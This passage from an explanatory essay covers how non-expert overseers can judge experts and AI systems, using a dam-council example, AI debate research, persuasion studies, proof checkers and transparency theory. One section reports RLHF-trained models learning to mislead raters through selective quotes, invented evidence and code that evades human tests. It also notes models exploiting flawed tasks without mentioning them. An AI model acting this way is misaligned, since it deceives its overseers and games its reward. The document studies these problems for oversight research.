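or less than one in a million. A judge who accepts the claim only after 20 right answers has a discriminating power of almost 100 points, without ever having compared the graphs.

The judge ignores the prover's manner and credentials, so Brewer's objections to lay judgement don't apply here. It knows the right answer to each question because it made the question up. In the same way, someone who can't taste any difference between two colas can pour them out of sight and test a friend who says they taste different.

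The council could test the controller much as it might test its reviewers, by giving it undated records from other dams and asking which nights came before a spill. A high score would show that the controller could recognise danger, but not that it had a good reason to open the gates in April. The graph test settles the disputed claim itself, because a prover whose claim is false can only guess. Few claims about why an agent acted can be tested that way.

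### Narrowing a dispute to one step

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers before a human judge. Each system has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge does not have to find them alone. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than refuting a lie. In their first experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. It was 59.4% accurate when the pixels were random and 88.9% accurate when two debaters chose them.

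Debate is most powerful when the arguers can divide their dispute into steps. Suppose the controller's flood forecast takes a million steps of arithmetic. Two AI systems agree on the starting data, but one says the calculation ends with the reservoir overflowing and the other says it doesn't. The council asks each for the running result after step 500,000. If they give the same number, their dispute must begin in the second half, and otherwise it begins in the first. The council then asks about the middle of that half, and keeps narrowing the dispute in the same way.

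Since 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million, about 20 halvings narrow the dispute to a single step, where the two systems agree on the input but disagree on the output. A councillor can check that step with a pocket calculator. The dishonest system can choose where to go wrong, but it must commit to a number every time the council asks, so it ends up defending an incorrect sum.

The council has checked one step in a million, and its verdict on the whole calculation is as reliable as its verdict on that step. This works only if the honest system can calculate the right value at any point the council chooses. The two systems must also disagree, because if both have made the same mistake, there is no dispute to narrow. The council learns only that the arithmetic is right, so the forecast will still be bad if the melt model handles rain on frozen ground badly.

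### Errors that nobody can find

Many arguments have no running total to compare, so a dishonest debater can divide a false claim into parts so that one part is wrong but nobody can tell which. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) calls this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrates it with prime numbers.

A dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number is prime, when it is actually the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly establish that the number isn't prime, but no known method would find its factors in a reasonable time. The debater supports the claim with a thousand statements. The first says that the number has no factor in a certain range, the second says the same about the next range, and so on up to the number's square root. The honest debater knows that exactly one statement is false but not which one, so if she can challenge only one,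 she has a one in a thousand chance of choosing correctly. Here she could show the judge the quick test instead, but other questions may have no such shortcut.

The judge sees a long argument in which the opponent can't find a mistake. A sound argument of the same length would look the same. Whether the judge accepts both or rejects both, the decision gives almost no help in telling sound arguments from flawed ones.

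*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* addresses this problem by changing the opponent's job. One system, the prover, divides its claim into parts as before. The other, the estimator, gives a probability that each part is true instead of having to find the false one. The prover must then pick a part and say whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that part. In the example, the estimator would give each of the thousand statements a 99.9% chance of being true. This implies that about one statement is false, which is enough to cast doubt on the claim. The prover can't show that any particular probability is wrong, because it doesn't know where the factor is either.

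This can make a sound argument hard for an honest prover to defend. Suppose the argument is a chain of a thousand statements, all true and all necessary. An obstructive estimator could again give each one a probability of 99.9%, which would make the whole chain look doubtful. The prover would then have to show that one of those figures should have been 100%, and the difference is too small to establish. The guarantee therefore assumes that the argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't change the conclusion. A case for opening the gates might meet this condition if it rests on several independent signs of a flood, but probably not if it rests on a long chain of inferences.

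The theory also assumes that people can answer the smallest questions correctly and that the AI systems argue about as well as the rules allow. Training might not produce systems that argue this well. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, note that a debate-based argument for AI safety would also have to assume that training converges and that the systems explore enough strategies.

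### Experiments with AI debaters

In early experiments, the debaters had information that the judge lacked. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had AI systems debate the answers to questions about a story. Only the debaters could read the story, but they could quote from it to the judge. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. Some of this gain came from the quotations. Elasky and colleagues point out that debate has less of an advantage when the judge can read the story too.

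Zachary Kenton and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, coding and logic, with weaker AI systems as judges. They compared debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for one answer. Debate usually did better than consultancy. But when the judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not consistently do better than the judge answering alone.

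Joshua Engels and colleagues (2025) studied how the success of oversight changes as the competence gap between overseer and system grows. They measured the gap on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect to score about ten times as much. They estimated how often a chain of overseers, each somewhat abler than the last, would successfully supervise a system 400 points above the first overseer. The estimate was about 52% for debate and between 9% and 14% for three other games, one of which involved finding malicious code. All the rates fell as the gap widened.

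The council also lacks both information and skill. If its main problem is that it hasn't seen the snow readings, two opposing experts can help a great deal by quoting them. The later experiments are more relevant to the lack of skill, which would remain even if the council had all the information.

Elasky and colleagues gave the judge all the available information. One AI system wrote a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and another said whether it agreed and why. A weaker system then judged whether the solution was correct. They compared this with consultancy, where the first system defended its solution unopposed. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect solutions.

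| Task | Debater | Judge | Change in score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |

The critic made a clear difference in three pairs and none in the other two. In the three successful pairs, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was hardly better than the judge at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections without checking them. These differences may explain the results, but with only five pairs that is a hypothesis. The gain came mostly from rejecting wrong solutions. Judges in the successful pairs endorsed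 them 7 to 10 percentage points less often, and rejected correct solutions about as often as before. A single critique did almost as well as a longer exchange.

This suggests that one independent written criticism of the controller's explanation may help the council more than several rounds of argument. The criticism has to contain something a councillor can check, such as "the forecast for the 14th was for no rain", and not just "the melt estimate is unreliable".

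In the newest experiment, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited non-experts as judges. They wrote pairs of statements, one true and one false, about ten little-known scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic airliners and mirror life. They balanced the groups so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the topic. Each judge chose a statement, read an exchange and chose again. In a debate, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements in three turns of at most 100 words. In consultancy, one copy argued for one of the statements, sometimes the false one, and the judge could ask it questions.

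A judge who must choose between a true and a false statement, and who is right with probability *p*, accepts true statements at rate *p* and false ones at rate 1 − *p*. The difference between these rates, 2*p* − 1, is the judge's discriminating power.

| What human judges had | Right before | Right after | Discriminating power after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | −2.5 points |
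| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 15 points |
| Debate, with a majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | 25 points |
| Debate, with votes weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | 31 points |

The council's hearing, in which the company explains its own conduct and nobody replies, closely resembles consultancy. On these figures, the council would learn nothing from it. Adding an opponent would make the council modestly better at telling sound answers from unsound ones, and also pooling the councillors' separate votes would make it about as good as the council in the earlier example that accepts 60% of unsound answers. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve their accuracy.

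The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table. The percentages for debate correspond to 38 of 92 judges before and 53 after. Chance would not easily produce a change that large, but these judges started well below 50%, which left them more room to improve than the consultancy group had. The two groups' final scores differ by 9 points, which chance could explain with so few judges. The researchers produced the voting figures by regrouping judgements they had already collected, not by running separate experiments.

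More confident judges were right more often. In the debate and discussion groups, 61.3% of all judges were right after the debate, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. A council might therefore refuse to penalise a company when most of its members are unsure, though this would leave many cases undecided.

AI judges had mixed results on the same statements. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also told some AI judges to start with a true or false belief, then had them discuss the case in panels. In panels of three copies of the same model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often than a wrong one (25.8% against 17.7%). In panels of different models, the pattern reversed (18.7% against 25.8%). A council that delegated its judgement to a panel of identical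 AI systems could therefore end up with the wrong answer even when one of them had found the right one.

Debate may not suit every judge. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two AI consultants resolve their differences step by step and the judge assesses the result. The procedure did 6.3% better than debate with the weakest judge, but 3.7% and 2.8% worse with two stronger judges. The paper suggests that weak judges find it easier to check a consensus than to decide between sophisticated arguments. But two consultants with the same blind spot would agree on the same mistake, and the weakest judge would be least likely to notice.

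### Persuasion without accuracy

If lay judges accept whichever case is more persuasive, they judge well only to the extent that persuasive cases tend to be true. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 people to test whether AI systems were more persuasive than experts. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal, discussed it by text message with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. The human experts included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They moved opinion 8.3 points more on a 100-point scale than a chat about something else did, and AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than they did.

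The AI systems won by making more checkable claims, about 37 per conversation. When the researchers limited them to human message length and speed, they made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%.

Participants could hardly tell whether the persuaders' claims were true. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had a correlation of only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). The feeling of having learned a lot was as closely associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. If the councillors judged the company's letter by how much they had learned from it, they would accept a long letter full of errors.

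This shows why a judge shouldn't treat being convinced as evidence, but it doesn't refute debate. Each conversation had only one persuader, whereas in a debate the opponent can write just as much and point out false claims. The participants were also giving opinions about policy and had no particular reason to look for errors. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants in the first three experiments again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A council might therefore benefit somewhat from waiting before it votes, although people may forget good arguments as easily as bad ones. It could also limit the length of the company's answer, as Carro and colleagues did with their debaters. A strict limit would force the company to choose its strongest points, but the company might leave out a detail that matters.

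### What a proof checker certifies

A program can check some arguments, so nobody has to be persuaded by them. Lean, for example, checks mathematical proofs. The writer states a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and Lean's small central part, the kernel, checks that every step follows from the definitions and axioms by fixed rules. The kernel applies the same rules to a student's proof as to one by an AI system far more capable than any mathematician. Someone who understands none of the mathematics can run Lean and see whether it accepts the proof.

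Apart from possible bugs, proof-checking software can check almost perfectly whether a conclusion follows from its premises. People still have to judge what the theorem means. Suppose the dam company supplies a formal proof that under its release rule the water level never exceeds 100% of the reservoir's capacity. If the proof defines "water level" as the reading of a sensor that can't go above 100%, the theorem is true even while water pours over the dam. Or the proof may assume that inflow never exceeds the largest flow on record. Lean can list the axioms a proof uses, and a reader can find the other assumptions in the theorem's statement, but people need other evidence to tell whether those assumptions hold in the valley.

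Mathematicians face the same difficulty when they use a proof checker such as Lean. Lean's library defines division by zero as zero, so that division always has a result. This convention is harmless to people who know about it, but a formal statement that involves division may not mean quite what an outsider expects. Someone must therefore compare the formal statement with the claim people care about. The checker also cannot verify an informal proof until someone translates it.

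The remaining task is much smaller, though. A proof might run to a hundred thousand lines while its statement and definitions fill two pages. A hydrologist who could never follow the proof can read the two pages and object to the definition of water level. The checker's result doesn't depend on when someone wrote the proof, so the company could produce it after the flood. A proof written then would show that the release was safe under the stated assumptions, but not that the controller opened the gates for that reason.

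### Judgements that do not reduce to a checkable step

The methods that work best all lead the judge to something it can settle alone: a coin toss it made itself, a single sum, or a proof that a machine can check. Calculations, computer programs and claims about what a document contains can often be settled this way. Experiments also use questions with known answers, so that researchers can score the judges. Elasky and colleagues call it a hypothesis for further work that their explanation also applies to tasks that no program can check.

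Value judgements often lack an endpoint of this kind. Suppose two AI systems debate whether the controller should have flooded twelve fields to spare two hundred houses a 5% risk. They may come to agree on the fields, the houses and the 5%, leaving only the trade-off between the farms and the houses. Debate could help separate that trade-off from the hydrology, but splitting it further produces no sum for the councillors to check. If the councillors disagree about the trade-off, there is no established correct answer to show whose verdict followed good reasons.

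Forecasts are hard to judge for a different reason. They have a right answer, but it usually arrives too late, and one outcome is weak evidence about the reasoning. Suppose one hydrologist puts the chance of an overflow at 70% and another at 40%, and the council thinks each equally likely to have the better estimate. If the reservoir then overflows, the chance that the first had the better estimate rises only to 0.7 / (0.7 + 0.4), or about 64%. Debaters can expose a misread gauge or an arithmetic mistake behind either figure, but they can't give the council a step to check that would test the assumption that this spring will resemble earlier ones. And after an early release of water, nobody can observe whether the reservoir would have overflowed without it.

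## How answering to people who cannot judge changes the agent's reasoning

A town council that cannot test a flood forecast may still affect how the dam company makes the next one. The company knows it will have to explain its water releases to people who know no hydrology, and it can prepare for that before it opens the gates. If doing so makes its decisions worse, demanding answers does harm, which is a stronger charge than claim (d).

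### Reasons that outsiders can follow

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, argues that it often does make experts' decisions worse. He builds on O'Neill's remark that people who know the public will read everything they write may "massage the truth". His argument has four steps:

1. Transparency to the public requires experts to justify their actions to non-experts.
2. Non-experts cannot grasp many of the reasons on which experts act.
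3. Experts therefore come under pressure to offer justifications that non-experts can grasp.
4. This pressure distorts what experts say and do.

The argument depends mostly on step 2, and Nguyen gives two grounds for it. First, some reasons can be stated in full but still take training to assess, such as a statistician's objection to a data analysis. Second, some reasons are hard to put into words. An experienced paediatrician can tell at a glance that a baby is ill from its skin tone, movement and eye contact, without following any rule she could write down. Beginners work from explicit rules, so an expert who is allowed to use only reasons she can spell out has to reason like a beginner.

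The distortion can take three forms. Suppose councillors could follow the reasons for 60 of the dam controller's 80 sound releases, but the other 20 depend on patterns in the snow data that only a hydrologist would recognise.

- Under what Nguyen calls Deception, the company makes all 80 releases and invents simpler reasons for the 20.
- Under Limitation, it makes only the 60 and keeps the gates shut on the other 20 nights.
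- Under Guidance, it begins to decide by what councillors understand. It might open the gates whenever the forecast is for heavy rain, even if the snow data show no danger.

Nguyen ranks Deception as the least intrusive because the experts still act on their real reasons. But it may be the most damaging to accountability, because it fills the record with false reasons that later investigators will have to recognize as false.

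How the agent's reasoning changes depends partly on what the evaluator can check. Nguyen describes how members of the US Congress criticised the National Endowment for the Arts, a public funding agency, because plays it had supported earned little at the box office. The agency could have replied that the plays were daring or brilliant, but a politician could not have told a sincere artistic judgement from a favour to friends. Ticket sales were public, so the agency could not invent them. It could have limited itself to plays that would sell reasonably well and chosen among those on artistic merit, or started choosing plays for their sales.

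Nguyen also discusses how the US State Department rated countries' efforts against sex trafficking by counting arrests and convictions. The anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, on whose work he draws, points out that reducing poverty also reduces trafficking, without any police action. A country that succeeds this way has fewer convictions, so it appears to be failing.

Non-experts choose such measures because they are unaware of the gaps in their knowledge. For example, people who don't climb tend to think the hardest rock climbs are steep overhangs with big leaps, but a decent climber finds many of these easy. In the earlier dam example, hydrologists wrote the public standard. A council that chose its own measure might instead count flooded fields, and the company could lower that count by never opening the gates early.

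Nguyen chose the cases for their starkness, so they do not show how common the problem is. Most also involve an imposed number, whereas the council asks for a letter. A letter gives the company more room to invent reasons, which makes Deception more likely than Limitation. However, Nguyen thinks that asking experts for the reasons behind each decision intrudes further into their thinking than measuring their results.

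Nguyen wants to keep some transparency. In *On “Transparency is Surveillance”*, a shorter version of the argument, he writes that it "really does help us fight corruption and get rid of bias". In his own profession, philosophy, departments used to hire people by an intuitive sense of who was good at the subject, which favoured white men, and it took plain numbers to expose this. Bias and expertise both depend on judgements that people cannot fully explain, so outside scrutiny tends to suppress both. Nguyen therefore prefers occasional investigations to constant ones, and review by other experts to review by the public.

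### Clients who can see what a manager bought

Nguyen's experts change their behaviour because outsiders would misunderstand them. Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, gets a similar result from a mathematical model in which nobody misunderstands anything. His numerical example is abstract, but it can be applied to a fund manager.

Each year either share A or share B will rise, with equal chances, and a manager can buy only one. Half of all managers are able and half are poor. When A is going to rise, an able manager's research always points to A, but when B is going to rise, her research is a coin toss. A poor manager's research is always a coin toss. No manager knows which kind she is, and each wants her clients to think she is able.

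Suppose the clients see only whether the fund made money. A manager who follows her research is right 75% of the time when A rises and 50% of the time when B does, or 62.5% overall. A gain raises the clients' estimate that she is able from 50% to 60%, and a loss lowers it to about 33%. (Prat gives 40% after a loss, but his assumptions imply a third.) She follows her research because being right is her best way to look able.

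Suppose the clients can also see which share she bought. If managers followed their research, clients would make the following estimates of the chance that a manager was able.

| | She bought A | She bought B |
|---|---|---|
| A rose | 67% | 0% |
| B rose | 50% | 50% |

Buying A never looks worse to clients than buying B, and it looks much better if A rises. A manager will therefore buy A even when their research points to B. Once every manager does this, they are right only half the time, and the clients cannot learn which managers are skilled. The clients earn less money and learn less about the managers than they would if they saw less.

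These clients reason perfectly and lack only the manager's research, so an agent may conform even when its evaluator reasons well. Asking the manager for her reasons would not help unless the clients could verify them, because she would say that her research had favoured A even if it had not.

The result holds only when buying B never makes a manager look good. If able managers also recognised a coming rise in B at least three times in four, they could follow their research even when clients could see their purchases, and the clients would learn more about them than from the returns alone. Watching an agent's actions is therefore sometimes useful, but it is harmful when people strongly associate one action with ability, as they might if they thought a skilled dam operator was one who spotted floods early.

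Prat shows, however, that an agent is less tempted to conform when results are easier to see, because an agent who ignores what it knows will fail more often. The worst arrangement is for the evaluator to see the action at once and the result late or never. The dam's early releases come close to this, because anyone can see the gates open but no one can see the overflow that a release may have prevented.

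Prat suggests that institutions should keep a decision confidential until its consequences are known. He reports that more than 30 countries have open-government codes, and all of them allow some secrecy while officials are still deciding. The dam company could likewise file its reasons with a regulator and publish them at the end of the flood season. But readers would then know how the season had gone and would have to guard against outcome bias.

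The model assumes that the manager cares only about her reputation, which exaggerates the pressure on most people. Prat mentions a 1992 comparison of real funds, which found that American pension funds earned less on their shares than mutual funds did, although professionals monitor pension funds closely. These professionals choose a fund after hearing its managers explain their strategy, while buyers of mutual funds mostly look at yearly returns. The finding fits the model, but the two kinds of fund differ in other ways that could explain it.

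Being watched can also make people stubborn. *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation* models a committee whose members discuss a question and then vote. When they do this in secret, they vote for whatever their pooled information supports. When outsiders can see both the discussion and the vote, members vote according to their own information. The less able members do so even if the discussion has convinced them that they were wrong, because changing sides would reveal that they are less able.

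### Expecting to explain yourself

Psychologists have tested how people think when they expect to justify a judgement to somebody else. Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this extensive research in *Accounting for the effects of accountability* and found that accountability could reduce bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse, depending on the conditions. People thought more carefully when they learned beforehand that they would have to explain themselves to an audience, did not know its views, and expected the audience to judge how they had reached their decision.

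Philip Tetlock explains the differences by assuming that people avoid mental effort when they can. If they know what the audience thinks, the easiest course is to agree with it. If they don't know, they have to consider objections from several sides. If they have already committed themselves, they look for arguments in their own defence. In some experiments, people who were held accountable found it harder to write off money they had already spent or to admit a mistake than people who were not.

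Accountability seems to improve reasoning only in exceptional conditions. In an interview published by Government Executive (2017), Tetlock said that most forms of accountability "do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice". He added that for accountability to help, people need to respect the audience and not feel pressed to justify what they have already said or done.

A hearing about the April release fails this last condition, because the company has already opened the gates and will want to defend that decision. But the company learns from the hearing that it will have to explain the next release, so the hearing may improve the next decision while producing only excuses for the last one. Bovens's kind of accountability concerns past conduct, but this evidence suggests it would do more good by making agents expect a hearing than through the hearing itself.

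Another problem is that if most councillors farm in the valley, the company knows what they want to hear. The town could draw a panel by lot after each release, so that the company could not fit its decision to particular people. It would be harder to ensure that the company respected the panel. Engineers who think their audience will accept anything have little reason to look for weaknesses in their own reasoning, though they may still worry about the questions an outsider could ask.

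Professionals at work may respond differently from students in a laboratory. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise either the most accurate information or whatever was acceptable to the people they felt they answered to. Hall (2015), in a review of accountability at work, lists other harmful effects researchers have linked to it, including more age stereotyping and flawed performance evaluations.

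These findings mostly concern what people know about an audience's opinions, not what the audience knows about the subject. One doesn't determine the other, since people may know a hydrologist's views but be unable to predict a layperson's. A direct test for the council would have engineers make the same forecasts for an expert audience and a lay one, without knowing either audience's views, and then compare the forecasts with what the river did.

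### Answering for the process or for the result

*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experimental research emphasising the benefits of judging people on how they made a decision, and points out blind spots in that research. The general finding appears to conflict with Prat's recommendation to watch results and sometimes hide the action.

Psychologists and Prat study different failures. The psychologists mainly study people who could think harder, and a person who must describe her method has a reason to use a careful one. Prat's manager has already done her research but ignores it because acting on it would look bad. Asking about method addresses the first failure, but it can make the second worse if the evaluator has fixed ideas about what a competent decision looks like.

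The evaluator's competence also matters. In the earlier examples, a good hydrologist who read the controller's reasons had 80 points of discriminating power, while a council that caught only a few contradictions had 5. If 70% of sound releases and 40% of unsound ones turn out well, a council that ignored the reasons and penalised every bad outcome would have 30 points, more than it had when it read reasons it could not judge, but far fewer than the hydrologist.

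If the council judged by results, it would penalise the company for bad luck in 30% of the sound releases, and the company might respond by avoiding any release that could go visibly wrong. The company could respond to being judged on its process instead by trying to look careful, with more meetings and the kind of defensive paperwork that Caputo criticises.

### Training a model to win approval

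Companies train AI systems partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and training adjusts the first model to produce answers the second scores highly. If the raters cannot tell good answers from bad ones that look good, training may reward both.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this on two tasks. In one, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests on it. None of the evaluators knew whether the model had produced its output before or after the training.

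The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model, one on ratings of answers to this kind of question and the other on a general collection of users' preferences between chatbots.

| | Change in approval | Share of judgements that were wrong | Wrong outputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific ratings | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
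| Programs | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The models' outputs were hardly more often correct than before. Readers did worse than chance when judging the outputs of the model trained on specific ratings.

Without being told to mislead anyone, the models learned to quote selectively, invent supporting evidence and argue consistently for false answers. Their programs became harder to read and contained fewer of the mistakes that people usually look for, so a partly wrong program could pass every test a student wrote. A detection method that examines a model's internals almost perfectly identifies models deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did no better than chance on these models.

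Both models had about seven billion parameters and are far behind current systems. For programs, the training reward was a stand-in for human ratings. People in a pilot study had checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests. The readers judged poorly partly because they lacked time, since people without a time limit had worked out the correct answers. Nguyen expects similar results from evaluators who lack expertise and from those who have it but are too busy to use it.

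Approval can work well as a training signal for a while and then stop working. In a simplified model, 80% of a system's answers are sound, 19% are clumsily wrong and 1% are wrong but very persuasive. Raters approve 90% of the sound answers, 40% of the clumsily wrong ones and 95% of the persuasive wrong ones. Each round of training multiplies each kind's share by its approval rate, then rescales the shares to total 100%.

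| Rounds of training | Sound | Clumsily wrong | Persuasively wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| 10 | 98% | under 0.1% | 2% |
| 50 | 84% | under 0.1% | 16% |
| 100 | 26% | under 0.1% | 74% |

At the start, these raters' verdicts separate sound answers from wrong ones by about 47 points, and ten rounds of training on those verdicts remove nearly all the errors. But the persuasive errors, which the raters like best, remain and eventually take over. When an agent is trained this way, a judge's average performance matters less than whether the judge prefers any kind of wrong answer to a sound one. If the raters approved only 85% of the persuasive errors, those would disappear too, but more slowly.

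People and companies can learn from an audience's approval in the same way. But the operators of a dam that makes four early releases a year have few chances to learn what a council likes, while a model can go through many thousands of judgements in training.

In Anthropic's experiment with flawed tasks, models rarely mentioned the flaws they exploited, so reading a model's reasons may not reveal what training has taught it. Training on judges' verdicts should reward persuasive errors less often if a capable critic helps the judges, as in the study by Elasky and colleagues. However, a model might eventually learn which errors the critic misses.

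### Do the penalties do the damage?

One reply is that asking for reasons does harm only when someone attaches a penalty to the answer. Prat's manager buys the wrong share because her clients might otherwise leave, and the arts agency had reason to fear for its budget. A council with little ability to judge could question the company in public without imposing any penalty. The specialists would still have to answer to outsiders, as Bendor and Swistak think they should.

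Removing formal penalties would reduce the pressure but not eliminate it. In psychological experiments, accountability often means only that people expect to have to explain themselves, and this alone can change their judgements. Nguyen describes academics who pursue a high citation score even when no job or grant depends on it. He thinks part of a score's attraction is that it replaces a difficult question about value with a clear one. When a magazine began to rank American law schools, administrators at first weighed the rankings against other aims, but within a decade most had made the rankings their main goal. A council that asks different questions every time gives the company less to aim at than one that publishes a score.

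Developers can ask an AI system for its reasons and let people judge them, but keep those judgements out of its training, so that training does not push the system towards reasons that people merely like. Some of that pressure would remain if the developers then released whichever version people had found most convincing.

### What unwatched experts do

Another reply is that experts who answer to nobody may do worse than experts who answer to a poor judge. The dam company might keep making its 20 unsound releases because it earns money from the turbines. Suppose regular questions from the council would stop 15 of these, but also the 20 sound releases that the company could not explain to laypeople. The town would then gain only if an unsound release did over a third more damage than the failure to make a sound one. That is unlikely if keeping the gates shut risks an uncontrolled flood.

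The answer would change if the company were worse. If 60 of its 100 releases were unsound, and questions stopped 45 of those and 10 of the 40 sound ones, the town would gain as long as releasing an unsound one did more than about 22% as much harm as losing a sound one. This fits Nguyen's view that close scrutiny makes most sense where corruption is likely and the stakes are high. But the council has to decide how closely to question the company before it knows how honest the company is, and the case studies don't include numbers like these for any real institution.

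The trade-off is easier when the question is outside the experts' field. Nguyen discusses COMPAS, a system that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Its developers had to decide whether to factor in a defendant's social and economic position. Doing so makes the predictions more accurate but may lead to longer sentences for poorer people. Engineers who build such systems have no special knowledge of fairness, so making them explain this choice to the public suppresses little expertise.

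The same goes for the dam company's choice of how many needless floods to accept to prevent one spill. But if the company had to justify only such choices in public, it would have a reason to present the awkward ones as technical. A hydrologist reviewing the technical part would need instructions to look for such choices and send them back to the council.
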